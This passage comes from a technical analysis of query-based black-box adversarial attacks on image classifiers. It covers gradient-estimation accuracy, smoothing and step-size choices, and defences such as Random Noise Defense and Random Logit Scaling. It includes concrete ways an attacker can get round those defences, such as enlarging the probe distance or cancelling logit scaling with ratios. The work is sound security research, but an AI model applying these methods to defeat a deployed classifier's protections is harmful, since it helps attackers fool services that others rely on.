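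Berahas and colleagues checked this with 10,000 simulated runs on a linear function of 32 variables. With one direction, the error was never smaller than the gradient's length. With 128 directions, four times the number of variables, the error was below half the gradient's length in only about half the runs. The formula predicts a typical error of √(33/128), or 0.51. For Inception-v3, the same accuracy would take over a million directions, whereas coordinate-wise differences give a nearly exact gradient with 268,204 queries. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no theoretical or practical advantage in standard optimisation methods such as line search, which picks each step's length by trial. Lei and colleagues describe the question as still under discussion.

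### The angle to the gradient

The theory behind that conclusion requires an estimate whose error is smaller than the gradient. An attacker can use a less accurate estimate, because it only has to supply a direction and the step size sets how far to move. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues therefore define the attacker's task as finding a unit vector with the largest expected inner product with the gradient. For a gradient of a given length, this maximises the expected cosine of the angle between the two.

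The cosine follows from the variance. The inner product of ĝ with ∇f averages ‖∇f‖². The squared length of ĝ averages its variance plus ‖∇f‖², which is ‖∇f‖²(d + 1 + q)/q. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives a typical cosine of

√(q/(d + 1 + q)) ≈ √(q/d) when q is far below d.

For q = 50 and d = 268,203, this is 0.014, so the estimate makes an angle of 89.2 degrees with the true gradient. The table gives the typical error and angle for other numbers of directions.

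| Directions q | Error relative to ‖∇f‖ | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 518 | 0.002 | 89.9° |
| 50 | 73 | 0.014 | 89.2° |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.061 | 86.5° |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.19 | 79.1° |
| 268,203 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 45° |

Even with as many random directions as input coordinates, the estimate is 45 degrees off. Independent Gaussian directions overlap, so some parts of the space are measured several times and others hardly at all. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) analyses mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. The expected squared cosine is then exactly q/d, which reaches 1 when q = d. With fewer than a few thousand directions, the difference hardly matters, because random vectors in such a large space are already almost perpendicular.

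### Why so poor an estimate can still serve

Nearly all of the error is perpendicular to the gradient, where a small move does not change the loss to first order. An estimate from one random direction has variance ‖∇f‖² along each of the 268,202 perpendicular axes and 2‖∇f‖² along the gradient itself. Its component along the gradient is small compared with the rest, but it always has the right sign if the slopes are exact.

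Cheng and colleagues work out how much a step is then worth. If the attacker moves a distance η against a unit vector v that has a positive inner product with the gradient, smoothness guarantees

f(x − ηv) ≤ f(x) − η∇fᵀv + (L/2)η².

The right-hand side is lowest at η = ∇fᵀv/L. At that step size, the loss falls by at least C‖∇f‖²/(2L), where C is the squared cosine between v and the gradient. A step along the true gradient has C = 1. With fifty perpendicular random directions, C averages 50/268,203, so the guaranteed fall is about 5,364 times smaller. But the estimate takes 51 queries instead of 268,204, which is about 5,259 times fewer. The guaranteed progress per query is almost the same, which is why the bound that Cheng and colleagues derive on total queries does not depend on q.

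By that reckoning, using fewer queries per estimate neither helps nor hurts, and an attack would still need hundreds of thousands of queries to match a single exact step. Real attacks need far fewer. Ilyas and colleagues ran the NES attack on Inception-v3 with an l_∞ budget and 100 samples per step. It succeeded on 77.8% of images within 10,000 queries, and the successful attacks took an average of 1,735 queries, or about 17 steps.

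A likely reason is that attackers are allowed to change an image much more than they need to in order to fool the classifier. In the ZOO tests, the white-box attack needed an average l_2 change of only 0.37 to fool Inception-v3 on ImageNet, while an l_∞ budget of 0.05 allows an l_2 change of up to 26. To use the whole budget, the attacker moves every coordinate by 0.05 according to the sign of its entry in the estimate. Taking signs lowers the cosine by a factor of √(2/π), about 0.8, so 50 directions give a cosine of 0.011 and the move covers about 0.28 along the gradient, three quarters of 0.37. With 1,000 directions it would cover about 1.3. Only the orders of magnitude are meaningful, because the calculation treats the loss as linear over a distance where it certainly isn't, and the white-box attack did not follow a single straight line. They suggest that an attack can succeed even when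 almost none of its movement is along the gradient.

Taking repeated steps also reduces the effect of estimation error. Each step uses new directions, so the perpendicular errors partly cancel while the movement along the gradient adds up. If the gradient stayed the same and the attacker stepped along the raw estimates, 20 steps using 50 directions each would move the image in the same overall direction as one step using 1,000. The gradient does change between steps, but slowly. Ilyas and colleagues measured a typical cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients.

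### The partial-sign experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested how much gradient error an attack can tolerate. They computed the true gradient of the classifier's loss for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign in a chosen share of the coordinates, and set the remaining signs at random. They then took a single step, moving every coordinate by 0.05 in the direction given by its sign. When they kept the correct signs in a randomly chosen 20% of coordinates, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

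A random sign is right half the time, so this attack had about 60% of its signs right overall. That is far more accurate than the estimate a practical attack computes in one step. If all the entries of the gradient had the same size, an estimate from 50 directions would get each sign right with probability 50.5%, and reaching 60% would take about 17,000 directions. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail even when 40% of the signs are wrong, but not that one step from 50 directions would be enough. The NES attack needed many steps.

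The experiment picked its correct coordinates without regard to their importance, whereas a gradient estimate is more likely to have the right sign where the gradient is large. With 50 directions, the estimate has the right sign about 52.7% of the time for an entry five times the typical size. Large entries affect the loss most, so the estimate is somewhat more useful than its overall share of correct signs suggests.

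### Can the attacker make better use of the same slopes?

The estimator multiplies each slope by its direction and averages, which seems a crude way to combine the measurements. A more careful method would treat them as equations. Let A be the matrix whose q rows are the directions, and let y be the list of measured slopes. The unknown gradient then satisfies

A∇f = y.

With 50 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit. Minimum-norm least squares gives the shortest, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y. The NES estimate is Aᵀy, apart from a constant factor. The two formulas agree if AAᵀ is the identity, which happens when the directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

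Ilyas and colleagues scale their random directions so that the squared length averages 1, and prove that the two estimates are close when q is far below d. With probability at least 1 − p,

⟨LSQ, ∇f⟩ − ⟨NES, ∇f⟩ ≤ O(√((q/d) log³(q/p))) ‖∇f‖²,

where LSQ is the least-squares estimate and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The right-hand side tends to zero as d grows with q fixed.

At the size of a real attack, the theorem's bound is too loose to be informative. For q = 100 and d = 300,000, Ilyas and colleagues compute a bound of (5/4)‖∇f‖² on the difference between the least-squares and NES estimates' inner products with the gradient, and describe the guarantee as non-vacuous. But the difference is at most ‖∇f‖² even without the theorem. The least-squares estimate is the projection of the gradient onto the space spanned by the directions, so its inner product with the gradient cannot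 exceed ‖∇f‖², and the NES inner product cannot be negative. Both inner products are typically only (q/d)‖∇f‖², or about 0.0003‖∇f‖².

The conclusion is still right, and comparing the cosines is a simpler way to see it. Least squares has a typical cosine of √(q/d), and the NES estimate has one of √(q/(d + 1 + q)). For 50 directions on Inception-v3, the two differ by about one part in 10,000, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by using least squares.

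Ilyas and colleagues go further and call least squares optimal, but their two proofs rest on different assumptions. The first assumes that the slopes carry independent Gaussian errors of equal size, in which case least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. This proof requires inverting a d by d matrix built from the directions, which is possible only with at least d independent directions, so it doesn't apply to an attack that uses only 50. For q far below d, they cite a result that minimum-norm least squares has the lowest variance among estimators that reproduce every measured slope exactly. Cheng and colleagues use geometry to reach a similar conclusion, that the gradient's projection onto the span of the directions is the best choice given the measured slopes. Any component outside that span would be a guess, and if the attacker has no reason to prefer one sign over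 the other, adding it lengthens the estimate without improving its expected inner product with the gradient.

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient except the measured slopes. Real image gradients are partly predictable, and Ilyas and colleagues used this to build a better attack.

### The cost of removing the bias

Ma and Huang's telescoping estimator, D_1 + (D_{n+1} − D_n)/p_n, corrects the first difference quotient with a randomly chosen later one and so removes the bias. The random choice of n can add variance of its own. For directions of length √d, they bound the variance of the resulting gradient estimate by

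(d − 1)‖∇f‖² + (3/4)L²d³μ_1² + (1/2)L²d³R, where R = Σ_n (μ_n − μ_{n+1})²/p_n.

The attacker can choose the probabilities to make R small. Ma and Huang prove that R is at least μ_1², with equality when p_n = (μ_n − μ_{n+1})/μ_1, so that each correction's probability is proportional to the gap between its two probing distances. The bound then becomes (d − 1)‖∇f‖² + (5/4)L²d³μ_1², the same order as for the ordinary two-point estimator. Halving the distance each time and setting p_n = 1/2ⁿ satisfies this rule, and this choice made every draw agree in the worked example. The leading term, (d − 1)‖∇f‖², is the scatter from random directions, which removing the bias does not reduce.

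Ma and Huang also propose versions that need fewer than the full estimator's four queries, because they compute only a randomly chosen part of the expression:

- The three-point version tosses a coin and computes either the first quotient or the correction. To stay unbiased, it must double whatever it computes, a factor that the printed formula omits. On a linear function the correction is zero, so the estimate of the slope is twice the true value half the time and zero otherwise. The variance is then (2d − 1)‖∇f‖², about double that of the full version, although the published bound includes no such increase.
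- The one-point version uses a single score, divided by a probing distance that can be arbitrarily small. Ma and Huang prove that its variance can be infinite. The height of the loss no longer cancels, and dividing it by ever smaller distances produces rare but enormous estimates.

In tests on quadratic and logistic losses with 16 to 4,096 variables, the three-point version had a lower mean squared error than standard estimators given the same three evaluations. If the code followed the formula as printed, part of that advantage would be an artefact, because halving an estimate dominated by noise cuts its mean squared error without improving its direction. Ma and Huang also fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In that test, the three- and four-point versions lowered the training loss faster than standard estimators for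 the same number of evaluations.

An attacker has less to gain from removing the bias. If all directions share the query at x, 151 queries give either 50 corrected slopes or 150 ordinary ones, so the correction triples the leading term of the variance. The benefit is small when μ is small, since a bias of 5% of the gradient's length changes the average inner product with the gradient by at most 5%. The telescoping estimator also sometimes draws a very short probing distance, at which any rounding in the returned scores can be larger than the difference being measured.

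## How large should the smoothing parameter be?

A smaller μ brings the smoothed loss closer to the real one, so with exact scores an attacker could make μ as small as they liked. But real scores are inexact because computers store them to limited precision, services often round them, and some defenders add noise. The two-point estimator divides the difference between two scores by μ, so a small μ magnifies any error in that difference.

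The worked example shows how μ can be too small or too large. The function x_1² + 3x_2 has an exact slope of −1 at (1, 0) along the direction (1, −1). Suppose the model rounds its scores to two decimals. With μ = 0.001 the probe scores 0.999001, which rounds to 1.00. The starting point also scores 1.00, so the attacker measures a slope of zero. With μ = 1 the probe lands on (2, −1), where the function is also 1 because the curvature has cancelled the slope, so the attacker again measures zero. With μ = 0.1 the probe scores 0.91, which rounding doesn't change, and the attacker measures −0.9.

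### Balancing curvature against score error

Suppose every returned score is wrong by at most δ. The difference between two scores can then be wrong by 2δ, which adds up to 2δ/μ to the error in the slope. By the smoothness bound, curvature adds at most about μLd/2 for a Gaussian direction, so the total error in a forward slope is at most about

μLd/2 + 2δ/μ.

The first term grows with μ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives Ld/2 = 2δ/μ², so the best choice is

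μ = 2√(δ/(Ld)).

At this value the two terms are equal and the bound is 2√(δLd). In the worked example, L = 2, d = 2 and δ = 0.005, so the formula gives μ = 0.071. A probe at that distance scores 0.93 after rounding, and the measured slope is −0.99.

With central differences, the error depends instead on K, the bound on how fast the second derivatives change. It is at most about

Kμ²d^{3/2}/6 + δ/μ,

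and the best choice is

μ = (3δ/K)^{1/3}/√d.

At the best μ for central differences, the error bound is 3δ/(2μ). If the scores become a thousand times more precise, the best μ for forward differences and its error bound both shrink by a factor of about 32. For central differences, the best μ shrinks by a factor of 10 and the error bound by a factor of 100.

In one kind of attack, the attacker chooses δ. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) proposed the OPT attack for models that return only a label. The attack looks for the direction θ in which the nearest misclassified point is closest to the original image, and it measures the distance along each direction by binary search. Stopping the binary search earlier saves queries but increases δ.

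Cheng, Le and colleagues prove that the attack reaches an average squared gradient of r² in a number of iterations proportional to d/r², if μ is at most of order r/(dL) and δ is at most of order μr². δ must therefore shrink with the cube of r, so halving r requires measuring each distance eight times more precisely, which takes three more queries per binary search. The printed proof omits a factor of 1/μ² from the score-error terms, which makes those terms grow as μ shrinks. Restoring it increases the bound but does not change the order of the result when r is below 1.

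### Why attackers can probe further than the bound suggests

An attacker rarely knows L, and the bound is very pessimistic because it covers the worst case over all losses with a given L. For an Inception-v3 image with scores rounded to four decimals (δ = 0.00005) and, for illustration, L = 1, the formula gives μ = 0.00003 and an error of up to 7.3. By comparison, a margin that falls from 1 to 0 over an l_2 distance of 0.37, roughly the distance the white-box attack in the ZOO tests needed, has an average slope of 2.7. If the bound were a fair guide, the error could be more than twice the slope, and the attack would be hopeless.

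The bound assumes that the loss curves as sharply as possible in all 268,203 directions. If it curved that sharply in only 100 perpendicular directions and were flat in the rest, the curvature term uᵀHu would average at most 100 instead of 268,203. Replacing Ld by 100 gives μ = 0.0014 and an error of at most about 0.14. The figure of 100 is only an assumption, but it shows how a probing distance of around 0.001 can be sensible even though the worst-case formula gives one about fifty times smaller.

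A simpler check is to compare the change in score with the rounding step. The slope along a Gaussian direction is typically about ‖∇f‖, so a step of μ changes the score by about μ‖∇f‖. With a gradient of length 2.7 and μ = 0.001, the typical change is 0.0027. This is easily visible in scores given to four decimal places, but rounding to whole percentages usually hides it. The Google Cloud Vision demo displayed whole percentages when Ilyas and colleagues attacked it. With such scores, the attacker would need a μ of about 0.004 for the typical change to reach one percentage point.

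### Saturated probabilities

When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image. In a two-class model where the true class has probability p, the probability margin is 2p − 1, and its derivative with respect to the logit lead is 2p(1 − p). If the true class leads by 10 logits, 1 − p is 0.000045 and the derivative is 0.00009, so the slope of the probability margin is about 11,000 times smaller than the slope of the logit margin. If the probabilities are rounded to four decimals, the true class has probability 1.0000 at both ends of the probe, and the attacker learns nothing about the slope.

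Even without deliberate rounding, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic stores p as exactly 1 once the lead passes about 17 logits. The rival's tiny probability is still stored accurately, because small floating-point numbers keep their relative precision. ZOO recovers the lead from it by taking logarithms.

Logarithms do not help when the service rounds to a fixed number of decimals. In the bagel photograph, "grand piano" started at 0.0006%, which a four-decimal service would return as 0.0000, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Taking logarithms also magnifies the error in small probabilities that survive rounding, because an error of δ in p becomes an error of about δ/p in log p. A larger μ may then help by moving some probes to points where the rival's probability does not round to zero.

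### Rounded pixels

The input can also be rounded. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If the attacker saves a probe as such a file, any change smaller than half a level disappears. With μ = 0.001, a colour value changes only if the Gaussian number drawn for it exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. About 95% of the values therefore round back, and only about 13,400 of the 268,203 in an Inception-v3 image change, each by a full level.

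Rounding does less damage than one might expect from that percentage. The surviving changes have the right signs and are larger than the attacker intended, so the rounded probe still has an l_2 length of 0.45, compared with 0.52 before rounding. If the loss is nearly linear over this distance, the estimate still points along the gradient on average, but with 46% of the gradient's length. A single estimate is noisier relative to that mean, because the attacker multiplies the score difference by u, which is no longer the direction of the probe. The typical cosine between the estimate and the gradient falls to about 52% of its former value, roughly the same as if the attacker had used 27% as many directions without rounding.

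An attacker can avoid nearly all of this loss by rounding first and then multiplying the score difference by the change the model receives. Alternatively, they can increase μ. With μ = 0.01, only 16% of pixels round back to their original values, and the loss of accuracy is negligible. Rounding would affect ZOO more, because it moves one coordinate at a time by 0.0001. If the pixel range has width 1, that is about a fortieth of a level, so every measured derivative would be zero.

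These figures apply when the current image's pixel values are exactly on the 256 levels, as the original's are. After a few steps, the values may lie anywhere between levels. If they are evenly spread, about 20% of the pixels change level when the attacker probes with μ = 0.001.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested a cruder form of input rounding in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They reduced the bit depth of images before they reached Inception-v3, so that each pixel had fewer possible levels. This harmed ordinary users far more than the attacker. The network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 62.5%, while the NES attack failed on 9.2% of images, which is within the 5% to 14% range they found on the unprotected network for different values of μ.

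### Values in use

Published attacks use a wide range of smoothing parameters, and the numbers are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Smoothing parameter | What the probe changes |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0.0001 | One input coordinate at a time |
| NES, as first published | 0.001 | Every pixel, with an l_∞ budget of 0.05 |
| NES, in Qin and colleagues' main tests | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
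| OPT | 0.005 | The search direction θ |

Ilyas and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for NES, but their budget of 0.05 appears in later tests as 12.75/255, which implies a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same μ would move each pixel half as far.

In OPT, the effect of μ depends on the probe's length relative to θ, not its size in pixel units, because only the direction of θ affects the distance that the attack minimises. If θ has length 1, a Gaussian probe with μ = 0.005 turns θ by about 8 degrees on a 784-pixel MNIST digit, but by about 69 degrees on an Inception-v3 image. Cheng, Le and colleagues used μ = 0.005 in all their experiments, and their printed algorithm does not fix the length of θ between updates.

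### Random Noise Defense

A small μ makes an attack sensitive to score errors, and a defender can exploit this by creating such errors deliberately. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Byun, Go and Kim showed experimentally that a little random noise in the input disrupts most query-based attacks. In *Theoretical Study of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Qin, Fan and colleagues analysed the method mathematically and named it Random Noise Defense. It takes one line of code and no retraining. For every query x, the defender draws a fresh Gaussian vector v and returns the model's scores at x + νv, where ν sets the strength of the noise.

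The attacker's estimate becomes

((f(x + μu + νv_1) − f(x + νv_2)) / μ) u.

If the loss is close to linear over these distances, the quotient equals

∇fᵀu + (ν/μ) ∇fᵀ(v_1 − v_2).

The first term is the slope the attacker wants, with variance ‖∇f‖². The second is noise with variance 2(ν/μ)²‖∇f‖². To reach the same cosine with the gradient as before, the attacker therefore needs about

1 + 2(ν/μ)²

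times as many directions. The length of the gradient cancels, so a steeper loss gives the attacker no advantage. All that counts is how far the defender moves each query compared with how far the attacker does.

With central differences, the factor falls to 1 + ½(ν/μ)² because the probes are twice as far apart. Although each direction takes two queries, the attacker needs about half as many queries in total as with forward differences when ν is much larger than μ.

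Qin and colleagues reach the same ratio through convergence bounds. For convex losses, their bound on the number of queries is proportional to

(1 + ν/μ + ν²/μ²) d²

for a given accuracy. For non-convex losses, the supplement gives a bound proportional to γ(ν/μ)d³, with γ(α) = ½ + √2α + α². When ν is 20 times μ, γ is about 860 times its value without noise, close to the factor of 801 from the linear calculation.

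These theorems give a sufficient number of queries for the attack to converge. A larger bound does not prove that the attacker needs more queries, although the supplement calls its result a lower bound. A guarantee for the defender would have to rule out every faster attack.

The non-convex theorem also requires a very small μ, so that smoothing hardly changes the loss. If the margin changes by at most 2.7 per unit of distance, μ must be at most 0.00007 to keep the effect of smoothing below 0.1 on an Inception-v3 image. Even weak noise would hide the change in loss over such a short step, but an attacker can use a larger μ than the theorem allows.

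Another theorem covers random-search attacks, which try a change and keep it if the score improves. If the true change in score is h and the loss changes by at most M times the distance moved, the probability that the noise reverses this comparison is at most 2Mν√d/|h|. This too is an upper limit on how well the defence works. With ν = 0.02 on Inception-v3, the limit is at least 1, and therefore uninformative, for any trial change with an l_2 length of 20.7 or less.

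### What happens when the attacker increases μ

Qin and colleagues ran NES on Inception-v3 for several values of μ and ν, with 1,000 ImageNet images, an l_∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table shows how often the attack failed, and its last column gives the factor from the linear calculation.

| μ | No noise | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 | Extra directions at ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
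| 0.0001 | 13.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 80,001 times |
| 0.001 | 11.7% | 71.1% | 76.2% | 801 times |
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 17.9% | 31.3% | 9 times |

The defence stops most attacks at μ = 0.001, the value Ilyas and colleagues used. If the attacker increases μ to 0.01, which requires no extra queries, the defence stops fewer than a third. The larger μ also works better against the undefended network, which contradicts a remark in the first version of the paper that attacks on ImageNet perform very poorly against undefended models when μ is 0.01 or more.

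Increasing μ further eventually hurts the attack. In the published paper, the NES failure rate on ImageNet rises from 5.1% at μ = 0.01 to 22.8% at μ = 0.05. The 5.1% matches only the undefended network in the table above, so the rise comes from too much smoothing, not from the defender's noise.

On the small images of CIFAR-10, the larger μ nearly defeats the defence. With μ = 0.001, NES attacks on a VGG-16 network failed on 43.7% of images when ν was 0.01 and 48.4% when ν was 0.02. With μ = 0.01, the failure rates fell to 0% and 6%, respectively.

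Some attacks do not recover in this way. On ImageNet, the Bandit attack, which carries a running gradient estimate from step to step, failed on 5.0% of images without noise at μ = 0.01 but on 58.6% with noise of ν = 0.01.

Label-only attacks do worst against added noise. At μ = 0.01, Sign-OPT, a successor to OPT, failed on 17.4% of ImageNet images without noise and 91.2% with ν = 0.01. Raising μ to 0.1 lowered the failure rate with noise only to 84.2%. A likely reason is that these attacks find distances by binary search, where one wrong label can send the rest of the search into the wrong half of the interval.

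### Averaging repeated answers

Since the defender draws new noise each time, the attacker can also send the same image k times and average the outputs. This divides the noise variance by k but requires k times as many queries. Researchers often call this averaging expectation over transformation.

For a gradient estimate, this is rarely a good bargain. With k repeats, the attacker needs 1 + 2(ν/μ)²/k times as many directions, and each direction costs k times as much. The total cost is therefore proportional to

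k + 2(ν/μ)²,

which is lowest at k = 1. A new direction averages out the noise just as well as a repeated one, and it also supplies new information about the gradient. When the noise is strong, repeating costs little but gains nothing. At ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, moving from one answer to ten raises the total only from 801 to 810.

Qin and colleagues' results with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries roughly fit this prediction. Averaging ten answers raised NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 76.2% to 78.1% and lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.4% to 44.3%. With ten times as many queries as well, the ImageNet failure rate fell to 69.1%. Increasing μ to 0.01, without averaging or extra queries, lowered it to 31.3%. The supplement reports 22.4% with both the larger μ and 15 answers per probe, at a limit of 150,000 queries.

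Averaging answers helps random search more than it helps gradient estimation. Square Attack, which tries changing square patches of the image, failed on 35.3% of ImageNet images when it used single answers and 17.1% when it averaged ten, under the same limit of 10,000 queries. It compares scores once to decide whether to keep each change, so a single misleading answer can make it keep a bad change or discard a good one. A gradient estimate already averages over many directions before the attacker moves.

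As the attacker averages more answers, the result approaches f_ν, the loss blurred by the defender's noise, not f itself. Qin and colleagues conclude from the terms that averaging leaves in their bound that it has limited power. But f_ν is the average loss that the defended service returns, so an attacker who lowers it far enough has fooled that service on most queries, whatever the original network would have answered.

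### The price for ordinary users

The defender cannot increase ν freely, because the noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary users' queries. On ImageNet, ν = 0.02 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered a WideResNet's from 94.9% to 91.0%.

For these two networks, Qin and colleagues let the attacker choose the best μ from four values between 0.001 and 0.05 and the best k from 1, 5 and 10. On ResNet-50, the defence raised the NES failure rate from zero to 24.5% and roughly tripled the average number of queries in successful attacks, from 1,032 to 3,042. On the WideResNet, NES still never failed, and its average rose only from 278 to 310 queries. There, the defence lowered accuracy by four points and gave almost no protection against NES, although several other attacks failed more often.

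Networks trained on noisy images tolerate more noise. With such training and ν = 0.05, ResNet-50 kept 71.2% accuracy and NES failed on 42.1% of images. The largest μ available to the attacker was also 0.05, which still leaves a factor of 3 in the linear calculation. Qin and colleagues did not test μ = 0.1, which would reduce the factor to 1.5 if the loss of a noise-trained network is smooth enough for such long probes.

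The supplement also compares Random Noise Defense with random resizing and padding of the input on Inception-v3. It reports that NES has a failure rate of 41.3% against Random Noise Defense and 37.8% against resizing. But its sweep lists 31.3% for a run with exactly the same average number of queries, so either 41.3% or 31.3% is probably a misprint. If 31.3% is correct, resizing protected better against NES.

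A later retest by other researchers found a slightly weaker effect. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that NES failed on 16% of images against ResNet-50 with ν = 0.02, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Its list of attack settings does not include μ, so it is unclear how much the defence's strength depended on the attacker's choice of μ.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that disturbs the scores without changing the label. For each query, the defender multiplies all the logits by a single random number m, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. Multiplying by a positive number keeps the classes in order, so accuracy stays exactly the same. The ratio between the probabilities of any two classes changes from p_i/p_j to

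(p_i/p_j)^m.

In the bagel photograph, "bagel" was 84 times as probable as "guillotine". With m = 0.5 the ratio would be 9, and with m = 10 it would be about 2 × 10¹⁹. Two identical queries can therefore return very different margins, and dividing the difference by μ makes the error larger. The wider range also saturates the probabilities, because half of the values of m drawn from it exceed 500, which pushes the top probability to 1 unless the classes are almost tied.

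In tests on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, the narrower range cut the success rate of NES from 99.3% to 57.8%, while Random Noise Defense with ν = 0.02 cut it to 83.8%. Both ranges made confidence scores less trustworthy. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. The defence gives no protection against label-only attacks.

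The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but not the value of m. It tests whether averaging answers helps such an attacker, using Square Attack on one CIFAR-10 network. With single answers, the attack succeeded on 36% to 40% of images, depending on the range of m. Averaging 10 answers raised this to between 43% and 55%, and averaging 100 raised it to between 72% and 74%. Against Random Noise Defense at ν = 0.02, averaging only 25 answers gave the attacker 95% success.

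Averaging is a poor way to attack this defence, however, because m multiplies every logit by the same amount. An attacker can cancel it by dividing one gap between logits by another. In the bagel photograph, "bagel" leads "guillotine" by 4.43 logits and "grand piano" by 11.99. Multiplying both leads by m leaves their ratio at 0.37. The ratio falls below zero when "guillotine" overtakes "bagel", provided "grand piano" is still behind, so an attacker can use it as a loss that needs only one query per value. Dividing by the spread of all the logits would also cancel m, without depending on a single class.

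This method works directly under the paper's threat model, in which the service returns the scaled logits. If the service returns only probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms to recover the gaps between the scaled logits, as long as the small probabilities have not been rounded to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ lose precision or become zero. For the bagel photograph, about 70% of answers would remain usable with the narrower range of m, but only about one in 150 with the wider range. The paper does not test an attack of this kind, so its success rates measure resistance to averaging and to attackers who ignore the defence.

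The same paper shows that adapting an attack to a particular defence can make it much more successful. AAA, an older defence, reshapes the scores without randomness so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves, which traps the attack in false minima. Against AAA, the unmodified Square Attack succeeded on 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 81.4% when the researchers made it reverse direction after ten unsuccessful steps.

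## How large should each step be?

Given an estimate ĝ of the gradient, the simplest update moves the image x to x − ηĝ, where η is the step size. If η is too small, the attack runs out of queries before it makes much progress. If η is too large, the loss may start to rise again partway through the step and can end higher than it began.

### The safe step

For this step, the smoothness bound reads

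f(x − ηĝ) ≤ f(x) − η∇fᵀĝ + (L/2)η²‖ĝ‖².

Suppose the attacker probes along one Gaussian direction, with μ so small that the measured slope is exact. Then ∇fᵀĝ averages ‖∇f‖², while ‖ĝ‖² averages (d + 2)‖∇f‖². The expected fall in the loss is therefore at least

‖∇f‖² (η − (L/2)(d + 2)η²),

which is largest at

η = 1/(L(d + 2)).

At that step size, the loss falls by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L(d + 2)) on average. With the true gradient, the attacker could use η = 1/L and guarantee a fall of ‖∇f‖²/(2L). The black-box guarantee is smaller by a factor of d + 2, which is 268,205 on Inception-v3.

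A step size of η = 1/(L(d + 2)) lowers the loss on average, and a single step of this size hardly ever raises it. For a particular u, the loss falls by at least (∇fᵀu)²(η − (L/2)η²‖u‖²), which is positive whenever η is below 2/(L‖u‖²) and the slope along u is not zero. When d is large, ‖u‖² is almost always close to d, so this step size is about half that limit.

Averaging q directions reduces the mean of ‖ĝ‖² to (1 + (d + 1)/q)‖∇f‖². The best step size becomes

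η = 1/(L(1 + (d + 1)/q)),

and the guaranteed average fall is q/(q + d + 1) times the white-box one. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent*, prove convergence for steps of at most 1/(24L(1 + d/q)), among other conditions. Their limit has the same form but a more cautious constant.

While q is far below d, the step size and the progress both grow almost in proportion to q, so averaging by itself saves few queries. With forward differences, going from one direction to 50 does nearly double the progress per query, because the directions share the query at x. The best number of directions, √(d + 1), is about 518 on Inception-v3 and yields only 1.6% more progress per query than 50 does. With central differences, no query is shared, and progress per query falls very slowly as q grows.

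### Why attacks fix the length instead

Like the formula for μ, this one requires L, which attackers rarely know. It is also very conservative. With the earlier illustrative values of L = 1 and a gradient of length 2.7, a safe step based on 50 directions lowers the margin by about 0.0007. At that rate, reducing the margin from 1 to 0 would take around 1,500 steps and 75,000 queries.

Another problem with a constant η is that the step length, η‖ĝ‖, varies with the estimated gradient. When the probabilities are saturated, slopes can be thousands of times smaller than usual, and the attack barely moves. Raising η to compensate makes the steps far too long once the classifier's confidence falls. In their own attack experiments, Sharma and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 0.1 for the η that worked best for each method, rather than computing it from L.

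The budget, on the other hand, is a distance that the attacker knows. Most attacks with a norm budget therefore discard the estimate's length and set the step's length directly. They take the usual PGD steps with ĝ in place of the gradient, subtracting ηĝ/‖ĝ‖ under an l_2 budget and η sign(ĝ) under an l_∞ budget. In both cases, η is now a distance in pixel units.

### The steepest direction in each norm

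The best step differs between the two budgets because the steepest direction depends on the norm used to measure distance. To first order, moving by −ηv lowers the loss by η∇fᵀv, so the attacker wants the v of norm 1 that has the largest inner product with the gradient. In the l_2 norm, this v is the gradient divided by its length, and the loss falls by η‖∇f‖. In the l_∞ norm, it is the vector of the gradient's signs, because each entry of v can be 1 or −1 regardless of the others, and the loss falls by η times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives.

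In the worked example, f(x) = x_1² + 3x_2 has gradient (2, 3) at (1, 0). An l_2 step of 0.1 lowers f by 0.36, while a sign step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.49. The sign step is also longer, with an l_2 length of 0.14.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues describe both the l_2 and l_∞ steps as projections of the gradient onto the surface of the unit ball. This is correct for l_2. For l_∞, the point on the cube nearest to a gradient of (0.5, 3) is (0.5, 1), but the step should be (1, 1). Their other description, the unit vector with the largest inner product with the gradient, gives the right step in both cases.

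### What a step gains from a poor estimate

The attacker takes these steps along ĝ, not the true gradient. For the l_2 step, the typical cosine of √(q/d) gives a first-order gain of

η√(q/d)‖∇f‖.

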